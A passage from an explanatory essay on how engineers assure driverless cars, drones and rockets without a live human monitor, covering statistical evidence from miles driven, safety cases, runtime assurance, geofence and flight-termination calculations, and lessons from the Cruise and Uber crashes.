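Kalra and Paddock's figures apply when mileage is the only evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, making this point in defence of their conclusion. In practice, engineers know something about a car before it reaches the road, and Zhao and colleagues worked out how much that knowledge may count.

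They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. The result is a probability that the failure rate is below the limit. The 95 per cent in the rule of three instead means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5 per cent of the time.

The difficulty is that a Bayesian calculation normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so detailed a belief. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states only her confidence *θ* that the car already meets some engineering goal *ε*, such as a death rate one-hundredth of the human one. Of all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement, they choose the one that is least favourable to the car. For a record with no failures, this means that the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit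 *p*. To reach confidence *c* that it is within the limit, the assessor then needs

*n* = ln[(*c* / (1 − *c*)) × ((1 − *θ*) / *θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

failure-free miles. With the human death rate as *p* and 95 per cent as *c*, an assessor who was 90 per cent confident at the start needs about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. One who was 50 per cent confident needs 273 million, almost the same as under the rule of three. A sceptic who gave the car only a 10 per cent chance needs 477 million, and somebody who was already 95 per cent confident needs none.

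The method therefore moves much of the dispute from the road test to the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, later turned out to be free of safety faults. They see the best prospects for justifying it in a simple safety subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop. If the subsystem contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The calculation would be the same if the starting confidence came from a developer's general faith in the product, but the evidence would be much weaker.

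### Simulation, proof and staged release

Simulation can supply far more test miles than road driving. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Engineers can also simulate icy bends and careless cyclists, which a test driver might wait months to meet. But they have to assume that the simulation resembles the real world in the ways that matter for accidents. If simulated children never run out from behind parked vans, billions of miles without a failure are no evidence of how the car would respond to a child who does. The rule of three, applied to these miles, gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator.

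Formal verification, such as model checking of written orders, covers every run of a model but cannot show that the model is accurate. Fisher and colleagues consider it impossible to describe the real world accurately in a finite model, because events are uncertain and quantities vary continuously. Engineers can use a simplified model and correct it as they discover errors, test a wide sample of situations, or monitor the system while it runs. Fisher and colleagues also propose putting the high-level decisions in separate software so that engineers can prove properties of those decisions, although the proofs hold only if the software receives correct information.

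In a staged release, the operator starts with a few vehicles under narrow limits, studies the results, and then expands. Unlike the other methods, this produces a record of the real vehicle operating in real conditions without a live monitor. It assumes that people can tolerate and will notice the failures at each stage, and that the next stage will resemble the last. The operator can use the rule of three to judge how fast to expand responsibly. After *n* clean missions, the next *n* could still include about three failures, and a stage ten times as long could include about 30.

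Kalra and Paddock think pilot studies may be essential, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. The argument for launching early is that cars may improve faster on the road and save more lives overall. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also warns that a crash by an unready car could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry.

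### The safety case

Each kind of evidence depends on different assumptions, so engineers must combine the evidence in a safety case and explain why together it is enough. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment, so the operating limits are part of the claim.

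Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American safety organisation, published the standard UL 4600 for autonomous products that no human driver supervises. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody will supervise the driving or be expected to step in. A developer therefore cannot answer a hard question by writing that the driver will deal with it. For a driverless shuttle on a short town route, the main parts of a safety case might look like this:

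| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim, with its limits | The shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, in daylight, at up to 15 miles per hour |
| Smaller claims | It detects people in time to stop; it stops if a sensor fails; it does not leave the route |
| Argument | Why these claims together cover the hazards that the developer has identified |
| Evidence | Brake tests, simulations, code reviews, test drives |
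| Assumptions | The town keeps the stops clear of parked cars; mechanics clean the sensors every day |
| Indicators in service | How often the shuttle detects a person later than the developer predicted |

UL 4600 requires the safety case to cover risk analysis, the design process, testing, the reliability of software tools, the integrity of data, and the vehicle's interaction with people who aren't driving it. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), includes long lists of prompts to keep developers from overlooking things. Later editions cover more of the tasks a driver would have handled. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) includes a change that lets an authorised occupant get out safely on demand, and the 2023 edition adds requirements for the vehicle's behaviour after an incident. The 2023 edition also defines more precisely one form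 of safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show, while the vehicle is in service, that a claim in the safety case is false.

The standard sets goals and lets developers choose the technology. This is sensible for products that differ so much, but it also allows a developer to meet the formal requirements with a long, unconvincing argument. How well the standard works therefore depends largely on whether reviewers look for hazards the developer left out or only check that every heading has text under it.

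There is little information about what developers do in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey answered between April and June 2019. Of the 110 people who got past the opening questions, only 34 answered the question on how they checked autonomous components during development. The reported figures were 20 per cent for simulation-based testing, 19 per cent for unit and integration testing (checking pieces of software separately and then together), 18 per cent for manual reviews of models or code, and 3 per cent for automated analysis of models, the category closest to formal verification. These are probably shares of all the answers given, not of respondents, since people could choose several methods and no whole number of people makes 19 per cent of 34.

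Other answers suggest that many projects had no special procedure for autonomy. Of 32 respondents, 18 had specifically checked the autonomous functions, seven had not, and seven said the question did not apply. Among 41 respondents, 24 per cent said their system had gone through certification. Yet 45 per cent of the 97 who answered a question about severity said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The researchers recruited respondents through contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and the space industry was heavily represented, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The data are also old; only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning, which would be surprisingly low today.

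### After an update

A clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues can combine miles in one calculation only if the car's failure rate stays the same, which strictly requires that neither the car nor its conditions change. The fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year, so if the developer installs new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. Taken alone, a month without a death supports an upper bound of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

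Learned components make this worse. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, and engineers have no complete written definition of a pedestrian to check it against. Zhao and colleagues conclude that machine learning rules out most of the established methods of assurance and makes evidence from operation more important. But retraining may change the network's behaviour in situations the developer didn't mean to affect, so evidence from operation also goes out of date sooner. In an earlier study of an operating system for uncrewed aircraft, Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues found that developers changed the autonomous components significantly more often than the others, and that the autonomous components had more faults for their size.

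Zhao and colleagues accept only as a first approximation that a simple safety subsystem keeps the overall failure rate steady when the learned part changes. The new version fails in different ways, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. Reusing an old component in a new vehicle raises a similar problem. In the developer survey, 19 per cent of respondents to one question had specifically checked software or other material that they reused, and 25 per cent of respondents to another had found bugs due to reuse.

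Withdrawing the system and certifying it again after every change is the safest way to handle re-approval, but Fisher and colleagues point out that this is sometimes unnecessary, because a change may not affect safety. A safety case helps people judge whether it does, since they can trace which claims rely on the changed part. For example, the brake tests still count if the shuttle's developer rewrites the software for its passenger display, but almost every claim about collisions needs new evidence if she retrains the network that detects people. Moving the shuttle to a different town also counts as a change, even if the software stays the same.

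Some evidence gathered before a major update can still be used after it. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to two failure rates, one before the update and one after, and let the assessor state what she can justify about how they are related. If she has good reason to think that the new version is unlikely to be worse, the miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about the new one. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) maintains that each software version needs some road testing of its own, because a version can be worse than its predecessor even when reliability is generally improving.

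Regulators can also plan for such changes. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that from the start require new evidence, for instance from pilot studies, and safety boards that review it on a schedule and adjust the requirements. DARPA, the US military's research agency, observes in its *Assured Autonomy* programme that existing methods assume a deployed system does not learn. It wants engineers to give only provisional assurance at the design stage and to keep monitoring and updating that assurance during operation. For an unwatched mission, the monitoring has to take place on board or between runs.

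### Rare situations, limits and fallbacks

Critics of all these methods can object that the worst accidents may come from situations too rare to appear in any test. Certification commonly assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance and that these hazards won't change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues doubt that this holds for complex autonomous systems. In aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

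Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that rare events can cause most of the harm a system does, so its average performance is a poor guide to its safety. They cite a Waymo recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software problem that could make the cars pass stopped school buses. Waymo had by then tested on public roads for many years.

Designers can reduce the variety of situations they have to test by limiting where and when a vehicle operates. A shuttle that runs only inside an airport will not meet a school bus, and one that stays in its depot when it snows does not need to drive on snow. A low speed also makes many collisions less serious. However, neither measure reduces the number of miles needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. A developer who wants to show that the airport shuttle kills fewer than one person in 100 million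 miles still needs about 300 million miles of driving at the airport.

Fallbacks can reduce the number of test missions needed. Suppose that a submarine may be lost on no more than one dive in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 dives without a loss. But 3,000 dives without a main-system failure would show that the main system fails no more than about once in 1,000 dives. If the owners also provoke 300 failures, and the submarine drops its ballast and surfaces every time, they have evidence that the fallback fails no more than about once in 100 uses. Multiplying the two bounds gives one loss in 100,000 dives, with about one-hundredth of the testing. Confidence that both bounds hold is somewhat lower than confidence in either one, at around 90 per cent. The owners also don't have to imagine every object that might trap the submarine, provided that it can detect that it has stopped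 moving and can get free by dropping its ballast.

This calculation depends on how well the 300 provoked failures represent the failures that occur at sea. If they were easier to survive, the fallback will do worse than its record. The two rates also cannot simply be multiplied if a single fault, such as a dead battery, could disable both the main system and the ballast release. Finally, the fallback won't start if the vehicle doesn't detect that something is wrong.

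## On-board checks and fallbacks that act without a person

On-board checks that replace a live monitor have to be more reliable than the system they supervise, so engineers usually try to make them much simpler than that system.

### A complex controller and a simple one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) with two sorting programs. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. She runs the fast program first and gives its output to the slow one, which has almost nothing to do if the items are already in order and corrects the order if they are not. As long as the fast program cannot lose or alter any items, she always gets a correct list, usually quickly.

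Sha and his colleagues had applied the same idea to control systems in the 1990s, in a design they named Simplex. Sha also pointed to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for designs of this kind. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for them, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. On a drone whose route a neural network chooses, the system repeats the following cycle many times a second:

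1. The complex controller, here the neural network, proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 metres per second.
2. An input manager collects the drone's position, speed and battery level and rejects readings that are stale or implausible.
3. A safety monitor predicts whether the drone could still stay within its limits if it carried out the command and then had to recover.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command to the motors.
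5. If it could not, the switch disconnects the complex controller and connects a recovery function, which might brake the drone and make it hover.

The third step needs a prediction because a drone can be well inside its limits and already moving too fast to stay there. A monitor that only compared the current position with the boundary would act too late. Designers also need a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the drone may switch back and forth between controllers at the edge of its limits.

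This design is attractive for unwatched missions because engineers need to verify only the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function. They can retrain the neural network without repeating that work, provided that the drone and its limits stay the same. But the guarantee covers only the limits written into the monitor, so a drone can stay inside its geofence and still spray the wrong crop.

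The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm. They ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

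A system with this kind of check still needs evidence gathered before launch. Earlier research cited by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues found that software for diagnosing and averting software faults during operation can add a layer of safety but cannot replace verification and certification.

### When a geofence has to act

A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. Suppose a multirotor drone is flying straight towards a geofence at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 ÷ 8, or 50 metres. If the switch to braking triggered only at the fence, the drone would stop at least 50 metres beyond it.

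Braking also takes time to begin. The position reading may be 0.2 seconds old, the monitor may run only every 0.1 seconds, and the motors may need another 0.2 seconds to respond. In that half second the drone travels 10 metres. If the satellite position can be wrong by 3 metres, the total comes to 63 metres.

That is still too little, because the complex controller remains in charge during the delay, and the monitor exists to guard against its mistakes. In the worst case, it accelerates towards the fence. If it does so at 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10.5 metres during the delay and starts braking at 22 metres per second, from which it needs 60.5 metres to stop. With the position error, the switch must trigger 74 metres from the fence. In general, the trigger distance is

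*D* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* + *e*

where *v* is the speed towards the fence, *t* the delay, *a* the greatest possible acceleration, *b* the braking deceleration and *e* the position error.

The same formula gives the distance at which a remote operator would need a warning. If she sees it and presses a button quickly, the total delay might be two seconds:

| Speed towards the fence | On-board check, 0.5-second delay | Remote operator, 2-second delay |
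|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 26.5 metres | 71.5 metres |
| 20 metres per second | 74 metres | 149 metres |
| 30 metres per second | 146.5 metres | 251.5 metres |

These distances limit where the drone can work. In a square field 200 metres wide, a drone can fly at 20 metres per second in any direction only within a central square 52 metres wide, which is 7 per cent of the area. At 10 metres per second, it can use 54 per cent.

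The trigger distance depends heavily on how quickly the drone can brake. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the trigger distance at 20 metres per second rises from 74 to about 94 metres. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its recovery function has to turn it. At 22 metres per second, a turn banked at 30 degrees carries it about 85 metres closer to the fence, so the monitor must switch to the recovery function at about 99 metres. If an engineer reused the first drone's 74 metres, the fixed-wing drone would leave the field even if the monitor worked correctly.

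### Rockets that destroy themselves

At a traditional US launch site, a safety officer tracks the rocket on displays. If it heads towards people, the officer sends a radio command that shuts down its engines or sets off explosive charges. An autonomous flight safety system moves this decision onto the rocket. The launch site needs fewer tracking stations and transmitters, and the response doesn't have to wait for a person and a radio signal.

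NASA developed an early version at its Kennedy and Wallops centres and tested it on a small research rocket in 2006 and on SpaceX's Falcon 1 in 2007. Its computers used data from satellite receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, to calculate the rocket's position and its instantaneous impact point, the place where it would land if its engines stopped now. The two can be far apart. Without air resistance, a rocket 50 kilometres up and moving horizontally at 1,000 metres per second would fall for about 100 seconds and land about 100 kilometres farther on.

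Safety officials loaded the rules before each flight. NASA described four kinds:

- thresholds for measurements such as speed or attitude
- boundaries that the rocket or its impact point must not cross
- gates, which are lines that the rocket must cross in the right place before it may continue
- a "green time", the longest that the rocket may safely fly without valid tracking data

Under the last rule, if the system stops receiving tracking data, the rocket may keep flying only until it could endanger someone.

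A flight safety system can fail to fire when it should, or fire when it shouldn't. NASA's prototype had redundant processors that evaluated the rules separately, and a further circuit combined their results. How such results are combined matters a lot. Suppose that each unit makes each kind of error once in 1,000 cases, and that the errors are independent:

| Voting rule | Fails to fire | Fires wrongly |
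|---|---|---|
| One unit decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two can fire | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 |
| Both of two must agree | About 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Two of three must agree | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |

Voting among three units reduces both errors, but only if the units fail independently. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, the active navigation unit and its backup ran the same software. A number grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed for it, and both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. A third unit with the same software would not have helped, because it would have failed in the same way. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

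SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system in February 2017, when a Falcon 9 carried supplies to the International Space Station, and later made it standard. Rocket Lab followed with its Electron rocket in New Zealand in December 2019. NASA also developed a unit for other companies to use. Electron first launched from Virginia with it in January 2023, after a delay of more than two years caused partly by errors that testers found in the unit's software. The FAA, the US regulator that licenses commercial launches, accepts autonomous systems, but they haven't replaced officers everywhere. NASA's Space Launch System still relied on a command from the ground on its first flight in November 2022.

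The first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, exposed a weakness in the fallback. When the rocket lost control, the rules and the check worked, and the safety system sent the command to destroy it. According to SpaceX, all the charges fired as expected, but the vehicle broke up only after an unexpected delay, which Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds. SpaceX changed the system and requalified it before the next flight.

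### Drones that lose contact

A drone that loses its radio link needs a fallback that keeps it intact. Operators usually have it hover or circle for a set time in case the link returns, then fly home by a planned route at a safe height. It might instead land at a chosen site, or continue its mission if that was approved. The wait needs to be long enough that a brief interruption doesn't send the drone home, but short enough to leave battery for the return.

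The battery sets a limit much like the geofence. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second through the air and travels 10 kilometres with a tailwind of 10 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to get there and nearly 17 to return against the same wind. If the outbound flight used half the battery, a rule that sent the drone home at that point would leave it without enough charge to get back. The monitor has to compare the remaining charge with the energy needed to return in the actual wind, and trigger the return while it is still possible.

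The drone must also follow the procedure when the link fails. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter during a flight in Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to its base, but because of a software fault it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

The FAA (2025) has proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Most commercial operators now need individual waivers for such flights. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for losing communication. They would also report losses of control or communication and malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area. The FAA would leave the response to the operator's procedures and the drone, but could learn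 from the reports.

The proposal would also change what a person does when the link works. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. A coordinator could not fly the drone by hand, because the proposal rules out designs that rely on a stick, pedals or throttle. The FAA would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading" (quoted in the trade publication DroneXL, 2025).

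Under the proposed Part 108, one coordinator could supervise several drones. The manufacturer's manual would set the ratio, according to the training company Pilot Institute, and the FAA says it would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case. It is less clear whether a person would always have to monitor the flight. The fact sheet lists the coordinator as a required position for operators that hold a certificate, which authorises higher-risk flights. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If that reading is right, the FAA could accept a drone that flies with no human monitor.

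Many operators dislike the limits on manual control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's review of the public comments, reports the objection that the limits remove human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground operations that rely on skilled pilots. The objection is serious for a pilot who inspects one bridge over a good radio link. It is much weaker for a coordinator with a dozen delivery drones, who could hand-fly only one of them and would first have to notice which one was in trouble. Manual control is also no help to either of them after the link fails.

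Part 108 is still a proposal. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on parts of it in a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. On 10 July the draft final rule went to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that it was still under review as the legal deadline of 7 December 2026 approached. Operators may not see large changes. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the transportation department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said the public version was "very much what's coming".

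### Where fallbacks fail

Runtime assurance depends on the vehicle being able to reach a safe state. A survey drone can land almost anywhere in an empty field, but over a crowded motorway it may have nowhere safe to land, and it can hover only until its battery runs out. A spacecraft can often wait in a safe mode until engineers send instructions, but not during a landing. Designers have to restrict the route or trigger the fallback earlier to keep the vehicle out of situations where the fallback can't save it. If they can't, they have to choose the least harmful outcome in advance, as officials do when they decide where a rocket's debris may fall.

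A check also fails if it uses the same wrong information as the controller. Suppose the geofence drone's satellite receiver reports a position 100 metres too far from the fence, and both the controller and the monitor use that position. The switch should trigger at 74 metres, but at that distance the monitor calculates 174. By the time it triggers, the drone is already 26 metres outside the fence. Proving the monitor correct would not help, because it works as designed and the error is in its input. A second receiver of the same type may not help either, because interference can cause errors in both. Engineers need a position source that fails for different reasons, such as inertial sensors or a camera, and a rule for what to do when the sources disagree.

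False readings can also make a protective system act when it shouldn't. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down if the wing was close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and false readings activated it repeatedly in two aircraft that were in no danger of stalling. The pilots were unable to overcome it, and both aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

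In other cases, the system has no sensor for the hazard. Part 108 would require all drones to avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Drones would have to detect other aircraft only in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. In most other places, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, although DLA Piper notes the complaint that their pilots could not detect the drones electronically. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, criticises the use of population density to decide where detection is required. Density helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but not how likely the drone is to meet a crop-spraying aircraft. The analysis recommends independent detection wherever drones may meet aircraft that don't broadcast, so that a failure in one layer of protection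 doesn't defeat the others.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car's automatic fallback injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. She was crossing a street against the signal when a car with a human driver struck her and threw her into the path of the driverless car in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then carried out its fallback, which was to pull over to the side of the road, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

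Cruise had programmed its cars to either stay where they were after a collision or move out of traffic, depending on the circumstances. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, since a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and city officials had complained about driverless cars that stopped in the road. Cruise and General Motors later commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software never correctly identified or tracked them.

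The pull-over manoeuvre therefore relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of her. A separate sensor under the car or a stricter rule for moving might have prevented the dragging. Moving after a serious collision may kill somebody, which is far worse than the blocked lane that usually results from staying still after a minor one. The software should therefore have required positive evidence that nobody was under the car before it moved, but it moved because it had failed to detect anybody.

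What happened afterwards also made it harder to learn from the accident. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff played officials a video of the collision the next day and left them to notice the dragging themselves. The staff did not describe what the video showed, and internet problems sometimes kept it from playing properly. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating that the company had withheld footage of the manoeuvre. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

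In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. It told the federal road-safety regulator that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a developer would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

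## What a live monitor adds and when it is worth requiring

A live monitor can notice hazards that nobody wrote into the orders or the on-board checks, but she can also look away, misread the situation or act too late. Anyone deciding whether to require a monitor therefore needs to know how often she fails, as they would with a sensor. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that measure a monitor who could not have changed any outcome adds nothing.

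### Whether there is time to act

To prevent harm, a monitor has to detect the problem, decide what to do, and act. If she is not on board, the pictures also have to reach her and her command has to travel back. All of this must take less time than the harm takes to arrive:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>link</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), and its software fails to recognise a lorry that has stopped 150 metres ahead. Without braking, the car will hit the lorry in 5 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ 14, or about 64 metres, to stop. At 30 metres per second it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has to start braking at least that long before the collision would occur. Adding the 0.3 seconds she needs to reach the pedal makes her action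 time 2.4 seconds.

Now suppose that a survey boat is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a yacht at anchor 300 metres away. It will reach the yacht in 200 seconds. With plausible but invented times for the other steps, the budgets in seconds look like this:

| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver reading a message | Remote monitor watching the car's video | Monitor of the survey boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
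| Detect | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 | 60 |
| Decide | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Link | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Act | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Total | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 100 |
| Time to harm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 200 |

The driver watching the road stops with 1.4 seconds to spare, while the one reading hits the lorry at about 25 metres per second. The remote monitor also stops in time, but another second of delay on the link would use up her margin.

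Like high speed, a short distance to an obstacle can make monitoring useless. If the boat is leaving a crowded marina and the next hull is 10 metres away, it will hit that hull in less than 7 seconds, but it needs 15 to turn or stop. If a bend hides the lorry until the car is 70 metres away, even a perfectly alert driver will hit it.

The same sum gives the longest time a monitor can safely look away. The boat's monitor needs 40 seconds for everything except detection, so she can look away from the screen for up to 160 seconds to do other work. (People who check on an AI agent at intervals face a similar calculation.) The driver can look away for only 2.1 seconds. Engineers can give her more time by slowing the car. At 15 metres per second, even the driver who was reading would stop well before the lorry. If engineers can't slow the vehicle or detect hazards from farther away, only an on-board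 check can act in time.

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Their radar observers were well trained and had every reason to try, but they missed more submarines as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main results in 1948.

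Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank clock face. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, recounts that performance dropped drastically after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break at that point restored it completely.

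*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review of research relevant to tank crews, puts the drop at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. A small fall in detections can mean a large rise in misses. An observer who goes from catching 85 per cent of the skips to catching 75 per cent now misses 25 per cent instead of 15, an increase of two-thirds. In many later studies the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. An employer who replaces monitors every two hours will therefore have them at their worst for most of each watch.

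One group of Mackworth's volunteers received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Another group saw a display of an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, with a warning to expect more signals there. This had no effect, so reminding monitors what is at stake may not keep them alert.

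Often the observers can still see the signals but have become less willing to report them. Psychologists separate ability from willingness with signal detection theory, which compares how often people correctly report a signal with how often they report one that isn't there. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, both rates usually fall during a watch, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are and demand stronger evidence before they respond. They seem to lose the ability to distinguish signals from non-signals only in very demanding tasks. A monitor who has become reluctant to respond will make fewer mistaken interventions as well as fewer useful ones, so an employer who counts only the mistaken ones may think the monitor has improved.

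Mackworth's percentages don't transfer directly to vehicles. His pointer skipped a step every 100 seconds on average, whereas a good autonomous system may run for months without a dangerous failure, and people detect rare signals less reliably. On the other hand, a car swerving towards a barrier is much easier to notice than a pointer skipping a step. People who practised with frequent signals also did better afterwards, even when the signals became rare, so a company could train its monitors by rehearsing failures far more often than they occur.

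### Taking over from an automated system

A monitor who notices a problem still has to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gave advice, and varied how much of the work it did. When the system failed, people who had let it do most of the work took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, meaning they understood less of what was going on. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, which is a problem for any job that consists only of watching.

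Researchers on automated cars measure takeover time, usually from the moment the car asks the driver to take control until she brakes or steers. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at something else. In a simulator experiment with no emergency, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

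In the lorry example, the driver has to start braking within 2.9 seconds. An average takeover would barely succeed and a slower one would fail, so a system designed around the average would allow many collisions. These experiments also make the driver's task easier, because the car tells her that it needs help. She gets no such warning if the car has failed to recognise the lorry. Even a driver who takes the wheel quickly may steer badly.

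### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and this timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

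| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
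| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. A live monitor can fill this sort of gap, since a driver can brake for an object without classifying it correctly.

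The designers relied on the operator to intervene. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. This delay was meant to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and her first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact. If the system could no longer avoid a collision by braking within its limits, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

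The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. The operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. These estimates seem slightly too short. The NTSB apparently subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time before impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. Based on the distances in the report, the operator would have had about 0.7 seconds more.

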